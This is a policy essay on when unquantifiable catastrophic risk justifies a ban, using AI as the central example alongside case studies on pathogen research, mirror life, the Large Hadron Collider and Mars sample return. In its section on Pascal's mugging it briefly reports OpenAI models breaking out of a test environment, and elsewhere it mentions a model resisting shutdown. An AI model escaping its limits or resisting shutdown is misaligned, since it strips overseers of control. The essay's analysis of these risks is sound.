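Requiring a safety case doesn't set a level of risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the standard "acceptably safe", which doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. One developer might accept a one in 1,000 chance of losing control of its model because it expected the model to cure diseases, while another might accept only one in a million. Both could write a safety case. To reject the first developer's case consistently, a regulator would need a maximum probability set in law or the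 authority to choose one.

The law would also have to specify who judges the safety case and what happens if the regulator doesn't respond. If a company's own managers could accept the safety case, the company would not really bear the burden of proof. When Kelsey was reviewing thalidomide, a new drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so she had to keep declaring the application incomplete to stop that from happening. If a training run could continue after 60 days without a response, a developer with a weak safety case might only have to wait for an understaffed agency to miss the deadline.

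## When does a risk that cannot be quantified justify a ban?

When nobody can show how large a risk is, the burden of proof determines who loses the dispute. Lawmakers still have to decide whether to forbid the activity in the first place, which is a simple choice if they know the odds. Suppose an activity is worth *B* to society, a catastrophe would cost *L*, and the probability of a catastrophe is *p*. Allowing the activity is worth B − pL on average and banning it is worth nothing, so the law should allow it when

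**p < B/L**

With B = 1 and L = 1,000, the break-even probability is 0.1%.

Now suppose the evidence supports any probability from 0.01% to 10%. Allowing the activity is worth +0.9 on average at the low end and −99 at the high end. The break-even probability lies inside the range, so the formula doesn't determine whether to ban the activity.

For AI, two of the inputs are also open to dispute. The first is B, because nobody knows how much of the benefit of advanced AI would come from the systems a ban covers. The second is the value of zero assigned to a ban, because secret or foreign projects might continue and leave some of the risk.

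As with a cap, lawmakers can decide on a ban despite a wide range of estimates if every estimate in the range supports the same decision. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a technology that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits lie, but a ban would be a mistake because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. Sunstein accepts that this method, breakeven analysis, fails when the possible costs and benefits both run from nothing to enormous sums. Lawmakers then need another rule.

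### Four ways to choose

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when the odds are unknown. The table applies four of them to the range from 0.01% to 10%, with L = 1,000 and three values of B.

| Rule | B = 1 | B = 60 | B = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: pick the option with the least bad worst case | Ban (−99 against 0) | Ban (−40 against 0) | Allow (+50 against 0) |
| Minimax regret: pick the option that could turn out least far behind the best one | Ban (99 against 0.9) | Allow (40 against 59.9) | Allow |
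| Weighted: average the best and worst cases | Allow only if the worst case gets under about 0.9% of the weight | Allow if it gets under about 60% | Allow |
| Expected value: choose a probability and use the formula | Allow if it is below 0.1% | Allow if it is below 6% | Allow |

*Maximin* chooses the policy with the best worst case and ignores all other outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why this can be foolish. In its example, policy A yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while policy B yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects A, giving up 8 in the first scenario to gain 1 in the second, even if the first is 99% likely.

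The table uses a mild version of maximin, which compares average results at the most pessimistic probability. A stricter version compares the outcomes themselves. It would ban the activity even at B = 150, however unlikely a catastrophe was, because a catastrophe would leave society 850 worse off.

*Minimax regret* takes lost benefits into account. It selects the option with the smaller maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option does than the alternative. If the true probability is 10%, allowing the activity is 99 worse than banning it. If the probability is 0.01%, the ban is 0.9 worse than allowing the activity. The rule therefore selects the ban.

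Maximin and minimax regret can differ on which choice is the cautious one. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. He values the lake's death at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. Someone following maximin would leave the lake alone, because the treatment could fail and produce both harms. Someone following minimax regret would treat it, because the largest regret is 5 from treating it and 7 from doing nothing.

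A common objection to minimax regret is that an option the rule rejects can still change its choice between the other options. Suppose B = 60, so the rule allows the activity. Lawmakers then hear of an expensive defence programme worth +30 if the risk is 10% and −100 if it is 0.01%. The rule rejects the programme, but the possible gain of 30 raises the largest regret from allowing the activity from 40 to 70, so the rule now chooses the ban.

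The *weighted* rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed, lets lawmakers decide how pessimistic to be, but they cannot use evidence to choose the weight they give the worst case. With B = 1 the choice hardly matters, because the rule would allow the activity only if they gave the worst case less than 1% of the weight.

*Expected value* requires a single probability. Lawmakers could treat every probability in the range as equally likely, which gives an average of about 5% and a value of −49, or treat every tenfold step as equally likely, which gives about 1.4% and a value of −13. Sunstein considers the first assumption arbitrary, because lacking a reason to favour one probability over another doesn't show that they are equally likely. Both assumptions lead to a ban here. If lawmakers thought the true figure was at one end of the range or the other, they would have to be more than 99%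 sure that it was at the low end to allow the activity.

The rules mostly agree when B = 1 because the range is so lopsided. The highest defensible probability can therefore matter more than the choice of rule. If better evidence cut the top of the range from 10% to 0.15%, the worst case would be −0.5 instead of −99. Minimax regret would then allow the activity, and so would the weighted rule if the worst case had less than 64% of the weight. Someone who wants a ban therefore has to defend the top of the range as well as point out that experts disagree.

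### Is a guess better than no number?

*Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) argues that regulators should state a probability even when they have little data. Its example is a factory that starts using a chemical known to cause cancer in rats at huge doses. An experienced safety official guesses that the chemical will kill one of the 100 exposed workers and give half of them ten headaches a year. If a life is worth $6 million and avoiding a headache is worth $20, protective masks would provide $6.01 million in benefits and cost $1 million.

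An economist who counted unproven benefits as zero would reject the mask rule. Masur and Posner argue that zero is also a guess, and a worse one, because it ignores the evidence from rats, the workers' complaints and the official's experience. They would require the official to write down her assumptions, check them once the rule is in force, and revise them.

Leaving out a number can also make a regulation easier to attack. The EPA once estimated that its limits on mercury from power plants would cost $9.6 billion and bring about $5 million in mercury-related benefits. It believed the limits had many other benefits but put no dollar value on them. The Supreme Court ruled against the EPA in 2015 because the agency had not considered costs before deciding to regulate, and the majority opinion emphasized the gap between the two figures. Many rules still lack such estimates. *Managing Uncertainty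 in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, reports that 11 of 30 major American rules the White House reviewed in fiscal year 2023 had no figures for either costs or benefits.

Stating a guess about an AI catastrophe would have some of the same advantages. The legal scholar Daniel Farber warns that leaving out catastrophes whose likelihood is hard to quantify, such as runaway AI, can seriously skew an analysis. But regulators would struggle to check the guess, because a few years without a catastrophe are little evidence of how likely one is. They could check only related predictions, such as how soon a model would be able to do a certain task.

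In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, the judge who worked with Ehrlich on the precision of legal rules, suggested using the numbers another way, by dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the probability of disaster at which the spending would break even if it removed the whole danger. In the example, a legislature that gives up 1 to avoid a loss of 1,000 is acting as if the probability were at least 0.1%, and one that allows the activity is acting as if it were lower. Each legislature then has to defend a figure, though the calculation can't show which of them is right.

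### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which you must choose between two options. The first will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the second will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it looks sensible to follow maximin and take the second option, even though maximin is a poor rule in general.

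Gardiner borrowed his explanation from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. On this account, planning for the worst is reasonable under four conditions:

- People don't know the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt them.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

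Buying insurance fits these conditions. Gardiner (2004) thinks climate change plausibly does too. Some of its possible effects are catastrophic, nobody knows the odds of abrupt changes, and stabilising emissions was expected to cost only about 2% of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out that with a permanent 2% loss, Americans would double their income in 2062 instead of 2060.

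For AI, the hardest condition to meet is that people care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option. Many people would accept a ban that delayed prosperity by two years as insurance. But if advanced AI would cure most cancers, patients would care a great deal about that gain. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls such possibilities "miracles" and treats them as a possible mirror image of worst cases. A rule based only on the worst outcome gives them no weight.

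Defenders of precaution can reply that some losses are so bad that no gain could make up for them. On the economist Jonathan Aldred's interpretation of the condition about gains, people can value a cancer cure as long as they think it couldn't compensate for the end of humanity. This view is coherent, but most people don't apply it to their own lives, since they accept a small risk of death whenever they drive to a party.

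Sunstein thinks maximin is generally a "terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off, but he makes four exceptions. In two, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also support eliminating the worst outcome, either because it is fairly likely or because it is bad enough to outweigh its low probability. The third is where the very worst outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones. The fourth is where nobody can assign probabilities at all, though even there he worries about high costs and the loss of extremely good outcomes.

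That last exception could support what Sunstein calls a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which governments would take elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks. He includes AI among the possible applications, but he doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and he describes the end of his 2024 essay as a "mildly desperate" request for help.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his conditions match people's intuitions about when to be careful. It argues that several precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. If so, a precaution can be justified without meeting Gardiner's conditions. His list is still useful for arguing about AI because it separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about how cautious to be. Gardiner thinks many critics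 of precaution are really denying that the conditions hold in a particular case.

### Choosing for other people

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons lawmakers might favour caution. They might not know the odds and so assume the worst about them, or they might give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds.

Buchak argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) for giving bad outcomes extra weight, without going as far as maximin. She imagines someone choosing between law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure at either is worth 0. The average values are 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so music is slightly better. But a cautious person might give less weight to the chance of success, for example by squaring it, which makes law worth 0.98 and music 0.1.

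Buchak thinks both choices are reasonable, because people may differ in how much risk they want to take with their own lives. But if you are choosing for others and don't know how much risk they would accept, she argues, you should presume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Climate policy affects future people whom nobody can ask, so she would accept very costly limits on human activity to reduce even a fairly small risk of disaster.

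Her argument could extend to AI, since most of the people a catastrophe would kill have no say in whether a company starts a training run. The philosopher Simon Caney makes a related point about climate change, where the people taking the risk get nearly all the benefit and others bear much of the danger. That is only partly true of AI, because a new medicine could help people who had nothing to do with developing it.

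Buchak's approach still requires a probability. Squaring the chance of avoiding a catastrophe lowers the break-even figure in the example from 0.1% to about 0.05%, still well inside the range. Lawmakers would have to raise that chance to about the tenth power to bring the break-even figure down to 0.01%, the bottom of the range. Many people would consider that much caution unreasonable.

### The value of keeping the choice open

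A temporary ban has an extra advantage because lawmakers can lift it, whereas extinction is irreversible. Economists call this advantage *option value*, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information.

Suppose lawmakers are 99.5% sure that the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01%, and think there is a 0.5% chance that it is 10%. With B = 1 and L = 1,000, allowing the activity now is worth +0.40 on average, which is better than a permanent ban. They could also wait a few years, giving up a fifth of the benefits, while researchers try to find out which figure is right.

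| Policy | Average value |
|---|---|
| Ban permanently | 0 |
| Allow now | +0.40 |
| Wait, learn the true probability, then decide | +0.70 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then allow | +0.20 |

Waiting is the best policy if the research has more than about a 40% chance of settling the question. A temporary ban can therefore make sense even when a permanent one would not.

White House guidance that applied until 2023 told US agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay has costs too. Agencies usually apply that advice to new regulations, so the activity continues in the meantime. For a technology that could cause irreversible harm, the same reasoning might favour delaying the technology instead. Masur and Posner mention a proposal to give rules expiry dates, which would make regulators revisit their estimates before renewing a rule.

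The calculation assumes that research can progress during the ban. If scientists can learn what they need only by building the forbidden systems, as Ball suspects, waiting forfeits a fifth of the benefits and achieves nothing. It also assumes that lawmakers will lift the ban when the evidence supports doing so. They might not, because an industry that doesn't exist yet has few customers or workers to lobby for it.

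Critics of a ban can also appeal to option value. A developer could release a model to a few users, watch what happens and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This would keep the choice open and sacrifice less than a ban, as long as the developer could still withdraw the model. It couldn't if thieves had copied the model or if the model could resist being shut down.

### Can precaution forbid every option?

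Sunstein earlier objected to a strong precautionary principle that would require regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment. He argued that regulation can endanger these things too, so the principle would forbid both regulating and not regulating.

James Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, applies this objection to AI in *Rules for Robots*. He argues that a ban might stop well-intentioned companies while rogue states and terrorists kept working, and that the surveillance needed for a worldwide ban could lead to global totalitarianism. He also points to golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years.

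Lawmakers should compare the dangers of regulating with the dangers of not regulating. The maximin rule does this by choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most precautionary principles apply only to severe harms, and that the harms from regulating and from not regulating are usually unequal. For example, delaying a valuable crop by ten years does serious harm, but people can still plant it afterwards.

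The comparison may still go against a ban. In the example with B = 1, suppose a ban would drive the work into secret laboratories and raise the highest defensible probability of a catastrophe from 10% to 12%. The worst case would then be −120 under the ban and −99 without it, so maximin would favor allowing the activity. If the ban instead lowered the highest probability to 2%, its worst case would be −20 and maximin would favor the ban. Maximin favors a ban that leaves some risk in place as long as it lowers the highest defensible probability by more than B/L, which here is 0.1 percentage points.

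Broughel suggests that the default should be resilience, by which he means relying on markets and on a richer society's ability to cope. Of his eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, he considers resilience the best approach in four and prevention clearly best in none. But in two of those four there is little or nothing to prevent, and in the other two prevention is impossible. The count also does not account for how likely each scenario is or how much is at stake.

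### Does a bare possibility prove too much?

If L is a trillion times B, the break-even probability is one in a trillion. Hardly anyone could rule out that small a chance of a new technology ending the world, so the formula would forbid almost all new technology. Broughel calls this *Pascal's mugging*, after a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money.

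Gardiner requires the outcomes to be realistic in order to block this move. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a threat by ordinary scientific standards, such as whether it fits what people already know and whether anything similar has happened before. A threat can meet these standards even when no one can give its probability.

Far-fetched stories about risk also tend to cancel out. Someone who imagines that a new chess program will destroy the world can just as easily imagine that banning it will, perhaps because its inventor would otherwise have gone on to stop an asteroid. Lawmakers have no evidence for either story, so neither gives them a reason to act.

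The case for restricting AI doesn't depend on the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. The median forecasts of researchers and superforecasters were all about 2% or higher, and even Ball's improvised figure of 0.01% is far larger than those in a mugging. If the loss were 1,000 times the benefit, the expected loss at 0.01% would be a tenth of the benefit, so Ball could allow the activity by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning without dismissing the danger as fantasy.

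Surveys of opinion are weak evidence, but there is also some direct evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. They didn't threaten humanity, but the incident showed that a system can escape the limits its developer sets. Critics can still deny that such incidents will lead to a catastrophe, and lawmakers have no precise test for when a threat becomes realistic.

Broughel would ask for empirical proof that the problem exists and that the proposed solution will work. This is sound advice for most regulation, but proof of the problem might arrive too late for a disaster that can happen only once. Broughel partly accepts this, since he thinks strict controls can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

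### What if the loss has no finite value?

Some people think that no number can represent the loss of humanity. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* argues that nobody can calculate anything when a variable could be infinite, and that precaution matters most where there is a risk of ruin.

Treating L as infinite also causes problems for supporters of a ban. The break-even probability becomes zero, so the law should forbid any activity with the slightest chance of causing extinction. But if any chance of extinction remains under the ban, the expected loss is still infinite. By this formula, a ban that cuts the risk from 10% to one in a million is no better than doing nothing.

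One rule is to choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin. This gives a clear answer but ignores every other consideration, so following it would mean giving up electricity forever to reduce the risk by one in a trillion. Another rule, maximin over outcomes, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of outcomes, so lawmakers could say that extinction is worse than a lost cure without saying how much worse. But it wouldn't help if extinction were possible under both options, because their worst outcomes would be equal.

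A stronger reply is that lawmakers need only a minimum value for L. Valuing the lives of the eight billion people alive today at $1 million each gives a minimum of $8,000 trillion. If the activity is worth $8 trillion, L is 1,000 times B, as in the example. Anyone who also values future generations, or who values a life at more than $1 million, will get a break-even probability below 0.1%. Evidence that supports a ban when the break-even probability is 0.1% also supports one when it is lower.

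The minimum has to include losses far in the future at a sensible value. Economists often discount future losses by a fixed percentage each year, which over long periods can reduce almost any loss to nearly zero. Gardiner repeats a calculation about flooding in Denmark, whose real estate was worth about $238 billion. At a discount rate of 5%, losing all of it in 500 years would count as a loss of $6 today. Discounting would reduce the losses from a catastrophe within the next few decades much less, so it matters more for the value given to future generations than for the value given to the lives of people alive now.

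### Conditions for a ban

Rawls thought the case for planning for the worst is strongest when all of its conditions hold to a high degree. The same is true of the case for banning an activity whose risk nobody can quantify. The table lists the conditions for such a ban.

| Condition | Empirical or a value judgement? | Disputed for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| There is credible evidence that the catastrophe could happen | Empirical | Yes. Many researchers think it could, but Ball is unconvinced |
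| The defensible range of probabilities extends well above B/L | Empirical, once people agree on B and L | Yes, especially the top of the range |
| The catastrophe would be irreversible and far worse than losing the benefits | Mostly a value judgement | Little for extinction, more for smaller disasters |
| People would give up little, or could get most of the benefits in another way | Both | Yes. It depends on how much medicine and growth would need the forbidden systems |
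| The ban would lower the highest defensible risk by more than B/L | Empirical | Yes. Foreign or secret projects might continue |
| Screening or other narrower measures would not do nearly as well | Empirical | Yes. It depends on whether tests can identify dangerous systems in time |
| For a temporary ban, the delay would probably bring useful evidence, and lawmakers would act on it | Empirical | Yes. Researchers may need to build the systems to understand them |

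## What did regulators do about other risks they could not quantify?

Governments have already had to decide how to handle a few activities whose chance of causing a disaster was unknown. The United States stopped funding certain experiments on viruses, and later any attempt to build a mirror-image bacterium. European governments let physicists run the Large Hadron Collider. American and European space agencies planned to bring rocks back from Mars under a numerical limit on leaks.

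### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists do *gain-of-function* research, in which they alter viruses to learn how a pandemic might start. This can help with vaccines and with spotting dangerous strains early. The fear is that an altered virus could infect a laboratory worker, or that a terrorist could obtain it, and that it could then spread around the world. In 2012, scientists agreed to stop some of this work for 60 days after two federally funded groups found evidence that bird flu could be made more transmissible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025).

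Expert estimates of the odds differed by a factor of more than three million. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby estimated that one laboratory doing such work for one year had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu groups, replied that his own laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used accident records from similar laboratories, while Fouchier had allowed for his laboratory's extra precautions.

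In October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) paused funding for selected experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. HHS, the federal health department, described these as studies that make the viruses more harmful or help them spread among mammals through the air. The pause affected only federal money, so laboratories with other funding could continue. It would end when the government adopted a new policy. Like the condition in the Sanders–Casar pause, this depended on what the regulator did, not on how dangerous the work was. According to the official statement, quoted in Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now*, the government expected to adopt the policy in 2015, but it did not do so until December 2017.

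In the meantime, a consultancy called Gryphon Scientific wrote a risk and benefit assessment of more than 1,000 pages. Good data on laboratory accidents were scarce, so Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. The assessment didn't settle the dispute over the odds because it mostly didn't estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic. NSABB, the federal advisory board on biosecurity, had begun its own review in October 2014 (NSABB, 2014). In 2016 it concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

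The 2017 policy replaced the pause with review by a panel in the health department. The panel would assess proposed research that was likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and could support it if, among other conditions, the benefits justified the risks. The policy did not set a maximum probability of harm. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years, because it saw only those that the funding agency referred to it.

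The COVID-19 pandemic changed the politics because many people suspected that a laboratory accident had started it, although nobody has proved this. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), in which he accused the previous administration of lax oversight. He gave officials 120 days to revise or replace a review policy that was due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They finished in July 2026, more than ten months late.

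The result, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents this as the first explicit prohibition on such work. But the ban is much less absolute than it sounds. It covers research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or harder to treat, if serious harm to society could follow. If a project only has the potential to reach one of these outcomes, an independent body reviews it to make sure it stays outside the ban. The policy gives no number for a substantial risk, so somebody has to judge when a risk qualifies.

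The drafters describe this as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Officials can check a list of named viruses in minutes, but a scientist could make something dangerous from a virus that isn't on it. The risk-based definition misses fewer dangerous projects but gives researchers less warning about which ones are illegal to fund. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology complained about how broad the categories are and said that stopping this work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

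The main penalty is losing federal life-science funding for up to five years, which is a serious threat to a university but not to a company that doesn't seek that funding. The 2025 order called for a plan to limit research without federal funding, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*. The 2026 policy assigns that problem to a working group and acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new statute. The law firm Jones Day (2026) gave the same account in mid-November.

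Over these 12 years regulators went from a pause to case-by-case review and then to a ban, although experts never came close to agreeing on the odds. The public mood and the administration changed much more than the estimates did. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures could have supported a ban in 2014, and Fouchier's still would not support one.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. *Mirror life* would be an organism with all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution couldn't produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse every molecule at once.

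In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explained that immune systems might barely respond to a mirror bacterium, because they recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check would also be unable to attack it. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

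They gave no probability for this, but they estimated that a decade or more remained. The Congressional Research Service reports that making mirror life within ten years would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. Two American grants for mirror cells in 2019 totaled nearly $4 million, about a thousandth of that.

Adamala and colleagues recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build it. They also wanted to prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, which would stop a project well before the last step. The AI proposals that restrict training compute or precursor abilities have the same purpose.

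The restriction would sacrifice little. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell, and Adamala and colleagues wanted no new limits on that work. Several of the scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria. Adamala had been a lead researcher on an American grant for mirror cells, according to the Mint opinion column *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. The column also reports that the voluntary moratorium has held.

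That is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in those two years. Not everyone accepts the warning. At a 2026 workshop of the National Academies, one speaker suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism that reproduces, and another thought it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting where participants talked mainly about how governance could develop alongside the science, rather than whether the work should ever happen.

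International bodies have mostly called for limits without setting them. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* asks governments to agree on "red lines" well before the technology is ready. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) mentions that some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want the United States to start on laws and treaties now because both take so long. According to Homeland Security Newswire's piece of the same title, they argue that there may be few reliable warning signs before the first mirror organism exists and no way to contain it afterwards.

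The firmest legal decision on mirror organisms so far is a footnote in the American policy of July 2026. It lists creating them as an example of dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. Like the rest of the policy, the ban doesn't apply to privately funded research or foreign governments.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would create a microscopic black hole that would slowly consume the Earth. CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider, responded with the *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), written by five physicists, most of them CERN staff.

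Their main argument was that the planet has survived collisions of this kind throughout its history. Cosmic rays have caused at least as many of them as the machine would in 100,000 lifetimes.

By the rule of three, 100,000 safe runs show only that the risk per run is probably below one in 33,000. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom also pointed out in 2005 that if a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to count it. The Earth's survival is therefore poor evidence by itself, and the physicists also relied on the survival of the Sun and other stars, which have been hit far more often.

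Critics also objected that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably be moving so fast that it would fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Many of these stars are very old, so any black holes they caught can't have been dangerous on that timescale.

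The *Review* concluded that there was no basis for concern and gave no probability. Other people's estimates varied widely. The physicist spoke of less than 10^−40, while Richard Posner had guessed one in 10 million a year for an earlier American collider. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which made the expected loss $60 million a year. Walter Wagner, who sued to stop the European collider, told a television comedy show that the chance was one in two.

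CERN's member governments had already spent billions on the collider, and no outside regulator had to approve it as safe from black holes. Wagner and another plaintiff asked a federal court in Hawaii for an injunction. The judge dismissed the case in September 2008 without deciding whether the collider was safe. She found that the American contribution, about $531 million, was too small a part of the project to give the court jurisdiction under US environmental law.

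In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson examined what a court should have done if it had reached that question. A judge can't check the physics, and nearly every expert who can either has a professional interest in the experiment or has close colleagues who do. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning also fails, as in Pascal's mugging, because an enormous possible loss can dominate the calculation even when its probability is tiny.

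Johnson suggested that a judge could still ask questions that don't require a physics degree, such as whether the underlying theory is still changing, whether the people behind the safety argument have made mistakes before, and whether they would lose by reaching a different answer. CERN does badly on the first question. Physicists first thought the collider was too weak to make black holes, then that any black holes would evaporate, and they added the argument from dense stars only in 2008, when the machine was nearly ready.

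CERN started the collider that September. Nine days later an electrical fault damaged its magnets and shut it down for more than a year. Physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. The Earth would probably have survived whether the true risk was 10^−40 or one in 1,000, so its survival does little to show which figure is closer to the truth.

### Samples from Mars

NASA and the European Space Agency planned to bring rock samples from Mars to Earth in a sealed capsule. Any organisms in the rocks might infect people or disrupt ecosystems. The US National Research Council judged in 1997 that significant harm was unlikely but that the risk was not zero. It couldn't give a more precise estimate because nobody knows whether Mars has life.

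A 1967 treaty requires countries to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from material they bring back from space. The treaty contains no number, so scientific advisers and space agencies had to turn it into a requirement that engineers could design for. In 2012 the European Science Foundation recommended that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle wider than 0.01 micrometres, roughly a ten-thousandth of the width of a hair, be below one in a million.

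This number measures whether the container fails. It leaves out the chance that a particle carries anything alive, the chance that an organism from Mars could survive and spread here, and how much damage it would do:

**chance of harm = chance of a release × chance that something alive gets out × chance that it spreads and does harm**

None of the three probabilities can be more than 1, so if the first is below one in a million, the chance of harm from a leak is too, even if Mars is full of germs that thrive on Earth. If the other two are each 1%, the chance of harm is below one in 10 billion. The agencies don't have to know which estimate is right, so whether the mission is lawful doesn't depend on an assessor's view about life on Mars.

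Engineers can estimate the chance of a release much as they estimate the risk of a rocket launch, because they know how often seals leak and capsules crash. In 2004 a NASA capsule carrying particles from the solar wind crashed in the Utah desert because somebody had installed its sensors backwards, so the parachute never opened. The designers of the Mars capsule planned to leave out the parachute and make the container strong enough to survive the impact.

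Biology still affects the limit because it informs the choice of particle size. Earlier plans applied the same probability limit to particles 20 times as wide, and the European advisers reduced the size because scientists had learned that smaller particles could carry genes between microbes. The value of limiting a measurable step therefore depends on how well someone has identified which step matters.

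The limit also misses harm that doesn't begin with a leak. Scientists might test a sample, wrongly conclude that it is lifeless and send it to ordinary laboratories. Planners can also abandon containment when it conflicts with another goal. NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts when they returned from the Moon, but it opened their capsule in the Pacific, which could have released any lunar microbes, because leaving the crew sealed inside looked dangerous.

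Nobody has tested the limit with a Martian sample. Congress withdrew its support for NASA's existing plan to bring one back in January 2026, mainly because of the cost. China intends to launch its own sample-return mission around 2028.

### What decided the outcome?

One natural guess is that governments ban an activity when it is easy to describe and few people lose by the ban.

| Case | Easy to describe? | Who would lose by a ban | Response |
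|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen research | No | Virologists, and the public if the research prevents outbreaks | A pause, then review, then a funding ban |
| Mirror life | Yes | A few research groups | A voluntary moratorium, then an American funding ban |
| Collider | Yes | Thousands of physicists, and governments that had paid for it | Permission |
| Mars samples | Yes | Planetary scientists and a few space agencies | Permission, with a limit on leaks |

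Mirror life fits the guess well. The collider shows that being easy to describe isn't enough, since a law against switching on one machine would have been very clear. Pathogen research shows that it isn't necessary either, although the difficulty of describing the research helps explain why the American policy needs a review body for doubtful cases.

Who loses by stopping seems to matter more. The scientists who gave up mirror bacteria could keep working on mirror molecules, but closing the collider would have wasted the money spent building it. Timing was part of this, because CERN published its best safety argument after that money was spent, whereas Adamala and colleagues published their warning before anyone had much to lose.

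Four cases can't prove any of this. The collider also had far better evidence of safety than the others, which may be enough to explain the different result. The pathogen decisions are harder to explain by the evidence, because officials who chose case-by-case review and those who chose a ban had access to the same wide range of estimates.

### How similar is AI?

The opinion column in Mint lists five reasons the mirror-life moratorium held: scientists agreed that the harm could not be contained, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part, the field was small enough to coordinate, no country had tied its standing to being first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work.

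AI compares poorly on most of these points. Researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely, companies have invested enormous sums, and Trump has described superintelligence as a race between countries. Some pioneers, such as Hinton and Bengio, have called for a ban, but they don't run the companies that would have to stop. The number of actors is less of an obstacle, because only a few companies can currently train the most advanced models, perhaps fewer than the laboratories that can alter a flu virus. But each company has far more to lose than a laboratory does, and others could join them as training gets cheaper.

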